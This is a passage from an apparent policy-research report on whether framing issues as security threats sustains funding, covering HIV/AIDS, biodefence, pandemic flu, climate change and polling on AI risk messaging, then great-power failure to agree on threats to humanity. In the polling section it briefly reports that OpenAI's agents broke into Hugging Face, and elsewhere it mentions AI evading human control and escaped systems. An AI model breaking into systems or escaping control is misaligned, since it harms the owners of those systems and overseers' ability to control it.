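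Some scholars doubt that HIV/AIDS was ever fully securitized. *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013) uses the case to show how doubts about the facts behind a claim can undermine securitization. The argument that AIDS was a security threat had this weakness, since it relied heavily on infection among soldiers. In August 2000 the U.S. Congress declared in law that AIDS threatened security in Africa, while admitting that nobody knew what share of African soldiers had the virus. Estimates ran as high as 40% in some countries, but researchers later revised such figures. Feldbaum counts the classification of public health data among the hazards of linking health to security.

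Acceptance also varied by audience. The Security Council accepted the claim, most of the American public did not, and no government used emergency powers because of it. Bush's staff kept the plan largely secret while they wrote it, but they did so to avoid delay by their own bureaucracy. Rushton's *Framing AIDS* discusses security alongside development and human rights as ways of presenting the disease in four major international statements. The dates are consistent with a modest role for the label. It probably helped get AIDS onto the agenda of heads of government in 2000, and a moral campaign with affordable drugs to offer then secured the money.

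The 2007 essay warned that presenting AIDS relief as a moral cause made it more optional, and that later presidents might abandon it. Funding peaked in 2010 and was still near that level in 2026. Dropping the security argument did not visibly shorten the programme's life.

### Biodefence

Bush proposed Project BioShield in the same address as PEPFAR, but presented it as protection against terrorists. Anthrax letters had killed five people in 2001. The Senate passed the Project BioShield Act unanimously, and the House passed it in July 2004 by 414 votes to 2. Legislators had already set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years, so the programme avoided the yearly competition for funds that had hurt civil defence.

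Drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine that nobody would buy in a normal year, so the government promised to buy products that regulators had not yet licensed. Before it could do so, the secretary of homeland security had to determine that a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent was a material threat to the population. The security label therefore became a legal condition for spending.

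The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a deadline. That year Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support products through the costly middle stage of development. When the ten-year fund ended, Congress went back to annual funding, starting at $255 million for 2014, less than half the earlier yearly average. By the early 2020s it was giving the programme around $800 million a year.

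Most of the early purchases were for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation, and smallpox no longer exists in nature. The purchases helped with natural outbreaks mainly as a by-product. Smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox, a related virus, so the United States already had a vaccine when mpox spread in 2022, although very few doses were ready to use. BioShield also paid for Ebola vaccines and treatments. Its most useful legacy for natural disease may be the power the 2004 act gave regulators to authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency. This power costs little to keep, and regulators used it for the first Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

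### Pandemic influenza

In 2005 a strain of bird flu that had killed more than half of its known human patients spread from Asia to Europe. That November, Bush announced a national strategy prepared by his Homeland Security Council and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6.1 billion within eight months. The government planned to stockpile vaccine for 20 million people and antiviral drugs for a quarter of the population, and to expand vaccine production enough to supply everyone within six months. Here too, the security label was not the only reason for action, since the government had just been humiliated by its response to Hurricane Katrina.

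A different flu strain caused a pandemic in 2009. Congress approved more than $7 billion in emergency funds, and the government handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its stockpile. The pandemic was milder than officials had feared, attention faded, and the government never fully replaced the masks. In 2018, less than two years before Covid-19 arrived, the White House folded its pandemic office into another part of the National Security Council.

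The plans were also too specific. Antiviral drugs for influenza do not work against a coronavirus, and Britain's Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Some of the investment lasted, including a vaccine factory in North Carolina that federal money helped build. A factory can make seasonal vaccine every year, while stockpiled masks have no use until an emergency and expire in storage.

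American spending on disease outbreaks abroad follows a similar cycle. KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026) reports that money for "global health security" has risen largely in response to outbreaks such as Ebola, Zika and Covid-19, and that the total has fallen in each recent year. But its share of the global health budget grew from 3% in 2017 to 10% in 2026, so some of the money added after each outbreak may last.

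### Climate change

Britain used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. China, Russia and many developing countries objected that the subject belonged elsewhere in the UN, and some feared that powerful states would use it to justify intervention. In 2011 the Council expressed concern that climate change might worsen existing threats. In 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. The attempt to have the Council treat climate change as a security threat largely failed because members who could block it never accepted it.

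Armed forces were more receptive. In 2007 a group of retired American generals and admirals described climate change as a "threat multiplier", meaning it makes existing sources of conflict worse. The European Union adopted the phrase in 2008. The Pentagon began to include climate in its main strategic reviews, and the US Army published a climate strategy in February 2022 that warned of a growing risk of armed conflict. In 2025 the second Trump administration told the Pentagon to abandon this work.

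Emissions policy began before the Security Council debate. Countries signed the main climate treaty in 1992, and Europe's carbon market opened in 2005. In 2009 American legislators tried to combine the climate and security arguments in a bill to cap emissions, the American Clean Energy and Security Act. The House passed it by seven votes, and the Senate never voted on it. The largest American climate law, passed in 2022, was called the Inflation Reduction Act. Its supporters promoted "energy security", but they meant secure energy supplies rather than protection from climate change. In 2025 Congress ended many of its tax credits early.

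Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are higher than they were in 2007. The label may have done more for adaptation, such as protecting bases from rising seas, than for reducing emissions. It can also direct money toward keeping out people who flee climate damage. Campaigners calculated that seven rich, high-emitting countries together spent at least twice as much on border and immigration control as on climate finance between 2013 and 2018. Those countries had other reasons to spend on borders, so the comparison shows their priorities but doesn't measure the effect of security framing.

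### Why before and after is not enough

American HIV spending abroad grew sixfold between 2003 and 2010. The increase followed both the Security Council resolution, which framed HIV as a security threat, and Bush's address, which appealed to compassion. The timing doesn't show whether either one caused it, because drug prices, the death toll, the lobbying coalition and the president all changed within about three years.

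Advocates are also more likely to call something a security threat when its victims are multiplying and officials have begun to listen, so the budget might have grown without the label. Researchers then tend to study the cases in which funding grew. HIV/AIDS has attracted a large literature on securitization partly because so much money followed, and a disease whose advocates tried the same language and got nothing would leave fewer records.

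It would be better to compare the labelled issue with a similar one that never received the label. Suppose, in an invented example, that spending on a labelled disease rises from 100 to 600 while spending on an unlabelled one rises from 100 to 400. The label's effect would be 500 in a before-and-after comparison, but only 200 after subtracting the 300 increase that happened without it. Malaria could serve as the unlabelled disease in a real comparison with HIV. It had no Security Council resolution in 2000, yet Bush created a dedicated programme for it in 2005, and Congress gave it about $1 billion in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because HIV had far better organised activists and the success of PEPFAR may have helped malaria funding.

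BioShield allows a cleaner test because its security label is a formal decision with a date. Researchers could compare agents that officials narrowly certified as material threats with those they narrowly rejected, and see whether spending on the two groups diverged afterwards. They would need access to assessments that are partly secret, and there may be too few agents for firm conclusions.

For HIV/AIDS and climate change, researchers could compare donor governments that heard the same warnings but used different language at home. Budget papers written before each decision would be stronger evidence than interviews given years later. If defence officials attended the meetings and the proposed sum rose after they spoke, that would be good evidence that the label accounted for part of the money. Experiments that vary a message's wording can isolate the effect of the wording on opinion, but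 a change in opinion may never affect a budget.

### Which programmes kept their money

| Case | Weight | Persistence | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | High, but most of the money came after Bush had dropped the security argument | More than twenty years, weaker since 2025 | Mostly treatment and prevention |
| Biodefence | High, with about $5.6 billion set aside in advance | More than twenty years, with a dip after 2013 | Mainly agents an attacker might use, with some benefit for natural outbreaks |
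| Pandemic influenza | High for a short time | Rose and fell with outbreaks | Influenza, with limited help against other viruses |
| Climate change | High in defence planning, low in emissions law | Reversed by a change of government | Bases and planning more than emissions |

Funding tends to last when it pays for a product that somebody depends on every year. Patients who stop taking HIV drugs will fall ill, so a government that cuts the budget can expect visible deaths. Companies that make anthrax vaccine have few customers apart from governments, so they lobby hard for renewal. Stockpiled masks and avoided emissions had no such defenders.

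A single responsible agency seems to help too. The 2003 law put all American HIV work abroad under one coordinator, with the rank of ambassador, who reported directly to the secretary of state. BARDA plays a comparable role for biodefence. Influenza planning was spread across federal departments, states and hospitals, and climate policy touches almost every part of government. The two programmes that lasted had both a single agency and a product, so the effects of the two cannot be separated with only four cases.

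A defined enemy matters less for sustained funding than the history of deterrence might suggest. Biodefence, which had an enemy, and HIV/AIDS, which did not, both kept their funding. Having an enemy may help a programme win votes quickly, as it did for BioShield, but it also limits spending to the threats that enemy might pose.

Governments can buy pills that patients would miss if the supply stopped, but there is no equivalent for AI catastrophe. The closest may be a service that other agencies come to rely on, such as safety tests that a system must pass before a hospital or power company can use it. One office would run the service, and its head would answer for the results.

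## How voters respond when AI risk is presented as a security matter

Security framing could change a politician's incentives in two ways. One is by persuading voters to reward precaution, so that a politician gains at the next election from preventing a disaster that might otherwise come decades later. In the earlier illustration, that gain would have to be worth about 3% of L to a politician with a four-year horizon.

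The other approach is to move the decision away from voters. Congress did this when it set aside ten years of funding for biodefence, and presidents did it when they ordered agencies to prepare continuity plans. This can work even if voters do not care about AI catastrophe, as long as they do not object. But it also gives them less chance to object if the money goes to the wrong purpose.

Most surveys and experiments test only whether messages persuade voters to want a policy. Persuasion changes a politician's incentives only if voters also rank the policy above other concerns and vote accordingly.

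### Whether the security label raises support

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters. The institute, which campaigns for cautious AI development, recruited respondents from online opt-in panels. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, and highest, at 78%, for mandatory safety and security standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

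These figures do not show that the security label reduces support by 19 points, because the questions described different policies and used different formats. The most popular option also used security language about preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The fairest comparison is among the three questions that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal.

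| Proposal | All voters | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 65% | 56% |

Support for national-security testing was 12 points lower than for safety testing. The gap was 7 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats. Some of the gap may come from details such as the word "mandatory". The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. Still, this suggests that the security label may change who supports a policy without increasing total support.

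Experiments on climate change provide better evidence, because researchers have randomly varied the reason given for a policy while keeping the policy the same. The largest recent one, *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Half read an introduction about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy shortages and the need to secure future supplies. The other half read about floods, droughts, food shortages and the need to avoid further climate change. Everyone then rated the same three European Union proposals, on renewable energy, energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax, from 1 to 7.

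Lindahl and colleagues expected the energy-security introduction to win more support than the climate introduction, but average support was 4.79 and 4.76 respectively, a difference well within chance. With a sample this large, they would very probably have detected a gain of a tenth of a point. However, neither introduction was neutral, so both may have raised support by the same amount.

The averages hide differences between groups. The climate introduction raised support among respondents who had said climate change was the recent crisis that most changed how they saw their future, and lowered it among those who had named the economy or immigration. Lindahl and colleagues describe the average effect as the sum of each group's change in support, weighted by the group's size. In an invented example, a security message about AI raises support for a policy by 6 points among the 40% of voters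 who worry most about foreign threats and lowers it by 4 points among the other 60%. The average effect is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Total support is unchanged, but more of it now comes from voters who worry most about foreign threats.

American experiments on climate change mostly agree that the effect of a national-security message depends on the audience. *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* compares three kinds of national-security message. The message about dependence on imported energy had the strongest effect, positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats. NewsLab summarises an experiment by Myers and colleagues in which a public health message worked best, while a national-security message could anger people who already doubted climate change. In a master's thesis by Lyons, however, a national-security message raised support for environmental policies among people recruited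 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, came closest to testing how much weight people give an issue, by measuring how important they considered climate policy. Messages about national security, human rights and the environment had no overall effect, and some evidence suggested they made Republicans consider the issue less important.

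Climate change may be a poor guide to AI, because Americans had divided over it by party long before these experiments. The AI Policy Institute found the parties two to six points apart on its main safety questions. There are therefore fewer hostile voters to win over on AI, but more support could be lost if security framing turned a shared concern into one party's issue.

### Extinction, weapons and jobs

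Advocates also have to choose which danger to describe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

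Messages about jobs persuaded people most, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction, a more familiar security danger than existential risk, did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although securitization theory puts such a threat at the centre of a successful attempt to turn an issue into a security matter.

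The method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked theme may have persuaded some people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaign could say, and one badly received message pulled down the mental health score. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, and the results support the strategy they recommend. They propose building public demand around jobs and children, then using it to win rules such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for harm. These rules would also help against catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign could stop at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

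An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which had no advocacy sponsor, shows a similar ranking. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking, but 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A security campaign seeking support from both parties therefore has a reason to talk about hacking. Some of the money it won would then probably go to network defences, which help against misuse and some escaped systems but do not make an AI system's goals safer.

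A third of the population sees a high risk of extinction from AI. That belief is widespread compared with concern about most other dangers governments plan for, and the people who hold it are a large enough minority to influence a party primary. But respondents weren't asked whether the belief would affect their vote.

### Fear followed by a way out

The wording of the remedy may matter as much as the danger. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (McGillen, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, reports four experiments on how people react when an issue is presented as a security threat. The main experiment used corruption in foreign countries as its topic because few people would already have firm views on it.

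McGillen recruited 900 people online and used about 830 responses. Everyone read the same two passages of a mock newspaper article, which presented foreign corruption as a threat to the United States and blamed it for some of the harm from Covid-19. Half then read about feasible steps the government could take, while the rest read that such efforts were difficult and often failed. Respondents reported their fear five times on a scale from 1 to 7.

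| Average fear | Before reading | After the first threat passage | After the second threat passage | After the first passage on remedies | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible remedy | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Doubtful remedy | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

People who read about a feasible remedy saw corruption as a greater threat than those who read that remedies often fail, although both groups read identical passages about the threat. They were also less likely to feel manipulated by the article. Within this group, a rise and fall in fear was associated with higher perceived threat (standardised coefficient 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more support for action (0.27). Peak fear alone predicted perceived threat but not support for government action. That support depended mainly on how severe people thought the threat was and whether they believed the government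 could reduce it.

These results fit the idea from securitization theory that a convincing case must offer a way out of the threat, and they suggest why a warning of extinction with no proposal attached, such as the 2023 statement, might alarm people without making them ask for anything. However, McGillen randomly assigned the ending of the article, not the amount of fear, so people whose fear rose and fell may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their opinions. The fear was also mild, with an average peak of 2.4 out of 7, and people may not respond to AI as they do to foreign corruption.

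The other three experiments tested whether reminders of death change how people respond to security claims, and McGillen found no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because thoughts of death make people defensive, though they acknowledge they have no direct evidence of this for AI. McGillen's results count somewhat against that explanation, and a simpler one is that people are unfamiliar with the danger.

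In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters, including 83% of Republicans, agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true share is probably lower, but it is very unlikely to be below half. The question left out how the switch would work, and the AI Policy Institute notes that researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. If fear followed by reassurance persuades voters, a politician could win support by promising a switch that nobody yet knows how to build.

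### From support to priority

Public support for regulating AI is already high, so the main obstacle to it carrying political weight is probably that people care more about other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the foundation, argue that lobbyists and officials largely decide policy on issues that get little public attention.

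Support for more AI regulation reached 66% in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, although it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. This resembles the earlier polls on nuclear war, in which people expected a disaster but worried about prices.

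Other polls that month had similar results. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, found that nearly seven in ten wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new rules and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

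The AI Policy Institute ran its survey a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Trippenbach's test took place nine months before. Either could give different results now. The break-in and later incidents may explain much of Navigator's six-point rise, but job losses, arguments over data centres or the general spread of AI may also explain it. If the incidents did cause the rise, they moved opinion more than message wording did in most of the climate experiments. Advocates might then do better to have a proposal ready for the next incident than to keep refining their wording.

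The later polls also show wider gaps between the parties. In Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, and in Navigator's poll the figures were 74% and 61%. These polls asked different questions from the AI Policy Institute's, so the gaps don't prove that AI is becoming a partisan issue, but they are a reason to be careful about the bipartisan figures from June.

None of these polls measured votes. Although 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, that does not mean they would choose a candidate because of it. Research on disaster prevention found the same gap between stated support and votes. A better experiment would ask people to choose between candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and health care varied at random, which would show how much of another benefit they would give up for precaution.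 Researchers would need to ask again months later, because the existing experiments mostly record opinions just after a single message and provide little evidence of whether those opinions last.

Such an experiment should also vary the speaker. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) did this for climate change. It showed 1,850 people an appeal about threats to either the environment or American national security, attributed to one of four sources. An AI version might compare a general, a scientist, a party leader and the head of an AI company, since voters could be persuaded by a warning from one of them but see the same warning from another as marketing.

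There is less evidence on whether voters would accept moving the decision away from them. The most relevant finding, from Navigator, is that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. That suggests some willingness to let unelected people decide, but not necessarily intelligence or defence officials. An independent safety regulator might therefore have more public consent than a classified programme, even if both lasted equally long.

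### Safety, leadership and military AI

Public support also has to be directed at the right danger, and many Americans care strongly about staying ahead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 37% chose 10 while 72% chose 6 or more. Concern about China becoming the leader was just as high. RAND concludes that the public shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a race.

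However, the survey included no question about what people would sacrifice for leadership. TIME reported an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024 that did. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, which made caution sound like the security option. People who would give American leadership a 10 could easily have chosen the careful approach. Together, the two surveys suggest that politicians can use security language to support either restraint or speed.

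Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested this choice directly in an older experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They first told all their American respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. They then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

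Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, one supporting more investment in military AI even if it worsened the race, and the other supporting cooperation with China even if the United States gave up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed an answer, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on either answer.

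The Musk article's effect is modest evidence that a warning about racing can weaken support for it. The Hawking article contained the same warning and had no clear effect, so it is unclear why the Musk article had one. Three articles and two statements gave six comparisons. If no article had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought without any security framing.

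Zhang and Dafoe also found almost no relationship between the two answers (a correlation of −0.05). Many people did not see investing in military AI and cooperating with China as alternatives. A government could therefore claim public support for either policy, and a poll about only one of them is weak evidence of which the public would choose.

More recent surveys outside the United States are mixed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries compared AI regulations with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. This gives some hope that security framing could lead to cooperation, though people were judging hypothetical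 rules that no rival state had broken.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Those who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military uses of it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One proposed explanation is the security dilemma, in which each state arms because it fears that others will. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before an adversary does. Another is that people who call AI risky simply consider it important. The survey found a correlation and did not test whether raising fear of AI increases support for military AI. If it does, alarming messages that don't specify whether the danger is a rival's weapons or a system nobody can control could win votes for building more powerful AI.

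## Whether the nation or humanity is being protected

Speakers who warn of AI catastrophe can describe it as a threat to the nation or to humanity. The usual response to a threat to the nation is to become stronger than its rivals, but this may not help if humanity is in danger, because rival governments would then have to accept limits together. AI catastrophe would threaten both, since a system that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it as much as its neighbours. Speakers can therefore choose either description, and their choice affects whether money goes to making AI safer or to building it before another country does.

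### Security for something larger than a state

Buzan and Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization, securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, in their 2009 article *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations*. It follows the same steps as securitization in the original theory. A successful macrosecuritization gives many smaller security issues a common meaning. During the Cold War, governments treated a civil war in Angola, a grain sale and a satellite launch as parts of a single struggle.

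The larger object being protected need not be humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver separate universal ideologies, whose followers want to save or spread a way of life they think best for everyone, from physical threats that endanger people whatever they believe. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) examines the four cases that scholars have proposed as macrosecuritizations: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The Cold War and the war on terror each had a human enemy, and each dominated the policy of many governments for years. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change had no such enemy, and they changed policy much less. Buzan and Wæver argue that middle-sized groups, such as states and civilisations, hold people's loyalty better than humanity does because a clear rival strengthens a group's identity.

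The political scientist Nathan Sears wanted governments to plan for humanity's survival. In *Existential security* (2020), he proposed a framework to use alongside two older ones. National security protects the state, and human security, an idea the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individual people. Existential security protects humankind from dangers of its own making that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Sears warned that officials who applied the national framework to such dangers could make them worse.

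Sears reasoned from weapons rather than morality. States have traditionally protected their citizens with armies, alliances and a balance of power, none of which would stop a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic once it had begun. According to the abstracts in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he concluded that the power to destroy had outgrown the institutions meant to provide protection. He also compared eight states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only the United States, Russia and China could destroy humanity. On that view, a speaker who wants to protect humanity has to convince very few governments, but no higher authority can overrule them if they refuse.

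### Why great powers fail to agree

Sears's doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), tries to explain why attempts to mobilize states against threats to humanity usually fail. He defines a failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger.

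Each powerful government has two competing views of the danger. One is that the technology threatens every country, and the other is that a rival might get it first. When the great powers see the threat as one to all humanity, they have room to agree on restraint. When the national view prevails, leaders fear their rivals more than the weapon and put their own country's power first.

Sears names three conditions that decide whether a government focuses on the threat to the nation or the threat to humanity. The first is the stability of the distribution of power, because a government that expects power to shift against it has more to fear from restraint. The second is the influence of domestic groups, since scientists, generals and ministries want different things and have unequal access to leaders. The third is what leaders themselves believe about which threat is worse.

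He studied three cases in detail: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. He looked at seven others more briefly. The great powers at least partly agreed on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. They did not agree on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent idea of a climate emergency, the loss of biodiversity, or AI.

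Belfield (2023), a colleague of Sears at Cambridge, questions some of these verdicts in the tribute *Nathan Sears*. Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention can count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thinks Sears overlooked an excellent example of great power agreement, the limits on anti-ballistic missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1972.

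### The attempt to control atomic energy, 1945–46

The best-known failure Sears describes is an attempt to put nuclear weapons under international authority, which came closer to success than any later one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to start this effort in 1944, before the atomic bomb existed. He urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project so that the allies could agree on control before an arms race began. Both leaders refused and agreed to have Bohr watched.

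After Hiroshima the idea gained official support. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the war secretary, advised Truman to approach Moscow directly, warning that the Soviets would become more suspicious if the Americans negotiated while displaying the weapon. In November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in December the Soviet government agreed. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, with no votes against, and asked it for a plan to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals.

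American officials then had to decide what control would mean. A group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked out a plan, which the State Department published in March 1946 as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The group reasoned that a country making reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making a bomb, and that inspectors could not reliably police national plants whose owners had a motive to cheat. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safe activities to national governments. The plants would be spread among several countries. If a government seized one, everyone would know at once, and the others would have perhaps a year to respond before it could build weapons.

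Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. On 14 June 1946, Baruch opened by telling the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones quotes at the head of his paper. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the system of control was working.

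Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

Each plan left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. Even if both governments had sincerely feared for humanity, they would still have had to decide who went first.

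Neither government waited for the answer. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. In August Truman signed an act that stopped American officials sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the talks continued without result until 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

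All three of Sears's conditions favoured the national story. Power was unstable, because one state had a monopoly that the other was determined to end. The scientists who wanted control had lost influence to officials who wanted secrecy. Neither Truman nor Stalin was committed to control.

A mistaken forecast also made the national choice look better than it was. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. That would have given the United States a monopoly for five presidential terms, but it lasted only four years. Officials who expect a long lead in AI might give up an agreement for a similarly short advantage.

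### Testing the theory against its own cases

Sears's explanation risks being circular. He counts a macrosecuritizing move as a failure if states do too little to reduce the danger, and he explains the failure by saying that national stories won. But a researcher may judge which story won by looking at what states did, in which case the explanation only restates the outcome. The theory is stronger where he uses conditions that exist before the decision, such as whether power was shifting. In a stricter test, people who did not know the outcomes would classify speeches and memos from before each decision.

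The definition also groups different cases together. Governments may accept that a danger threatens everyone and still do too little, which is roughly what has happened with climate change. They may also reduce a danger without ever treating it as a question of survival. Sears's theory is about persuasion, but neither outcome depends on persuasion alone.

The bigger problem is that the issues differed in what a remedy would require. The outcomes in the table below are Sears's. The other two columns are rough judgements about the kind of remedy campaigners wanted.

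| Issue | Outcome | Cost to the great powers | Could others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Partial agreement | Low, since few firms made the chemicals and substitutes were coming | Yes, from production and trade records |
| Nuclear winter | Partial agreement | Low, since they could cut arsenals and keep deterrence | Mostly, by satellite |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial agreement | Very low, since they kept their own | Mostly, through inspections |
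| Biological weapons | Partial agreement | Low, since they had nuclear weapons | No |
| Control of atomic energy, 1945–46 | Failure | Very high | Only with wide access to Soviet territory |
| Ban on nuclear weapons | Failure | Very high | Difficult, since warheads are easy to hide |
| Climate change (two cases) | Failure | High | Largely |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | High | Partly |
| AI | Failure so far | Possibly very high | Difficult at present |

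In every case, the outcome depended on how much states had to give up. It did not track whether they could check each other's compliance, because they agreed to ban biological weapons with no means of verifying the ban and failed to cut carbon emissions, which they can measure fairly well. A sceptic could conclude that great powers protect humanity when it requires little sacrifice, and that they use stories about survival to explain the decision afterwards.

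Sears has a reasonable defence. How large a sacrifice seems depends partly on which danger leaders fear most, since giving up a monopoly on the bomb looks ruinous only to someone who regards the rival as the main danger. Separating the effect of the sacrifice from the effect of leaders' beliefs would require a case in which they accepted a demanding remedy because they feared for humanity, or refused an easy one because they feared a rival. The agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles comes closest. Both superpowers agreed to leave most of their territory undefended, which was a large sacrifice. But each did so because it expected a race in defences to make its own country less safe, so concern for humanity isn't needed to explain the agreement. The United States withdrew in 2002, thirty years after signing.

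If the sacrifices restraint requires explain even half of the pattern, people who want an agreement on AI should spend less effort on warnings and more on reducing those sacrifices. Chemical firms could accept the ozone treaty more easily because they expected to sell substitutes. The equivalents for AI might be safe systems that do most of what dangerous ones would do, and ways of checking what a rival is training without exposing its other secrets.

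### Who speaks for humanity

The obvious alternative to a national framing is to speak for all of humanity, but Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a commentary on Sears's article of the same name, question who gets to define humanity and choose the means of protecting it. Governments have often officially justified wars and interventions as protecting humanity or civilisation, and past definitions of humanity left out people whom Europeans classed as savages. Speaking of a single "humanity" can also hide that some countries create most of the danger while others are more exposed to it. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would in practice pursue existential security in ways that extend existing hierarchies.

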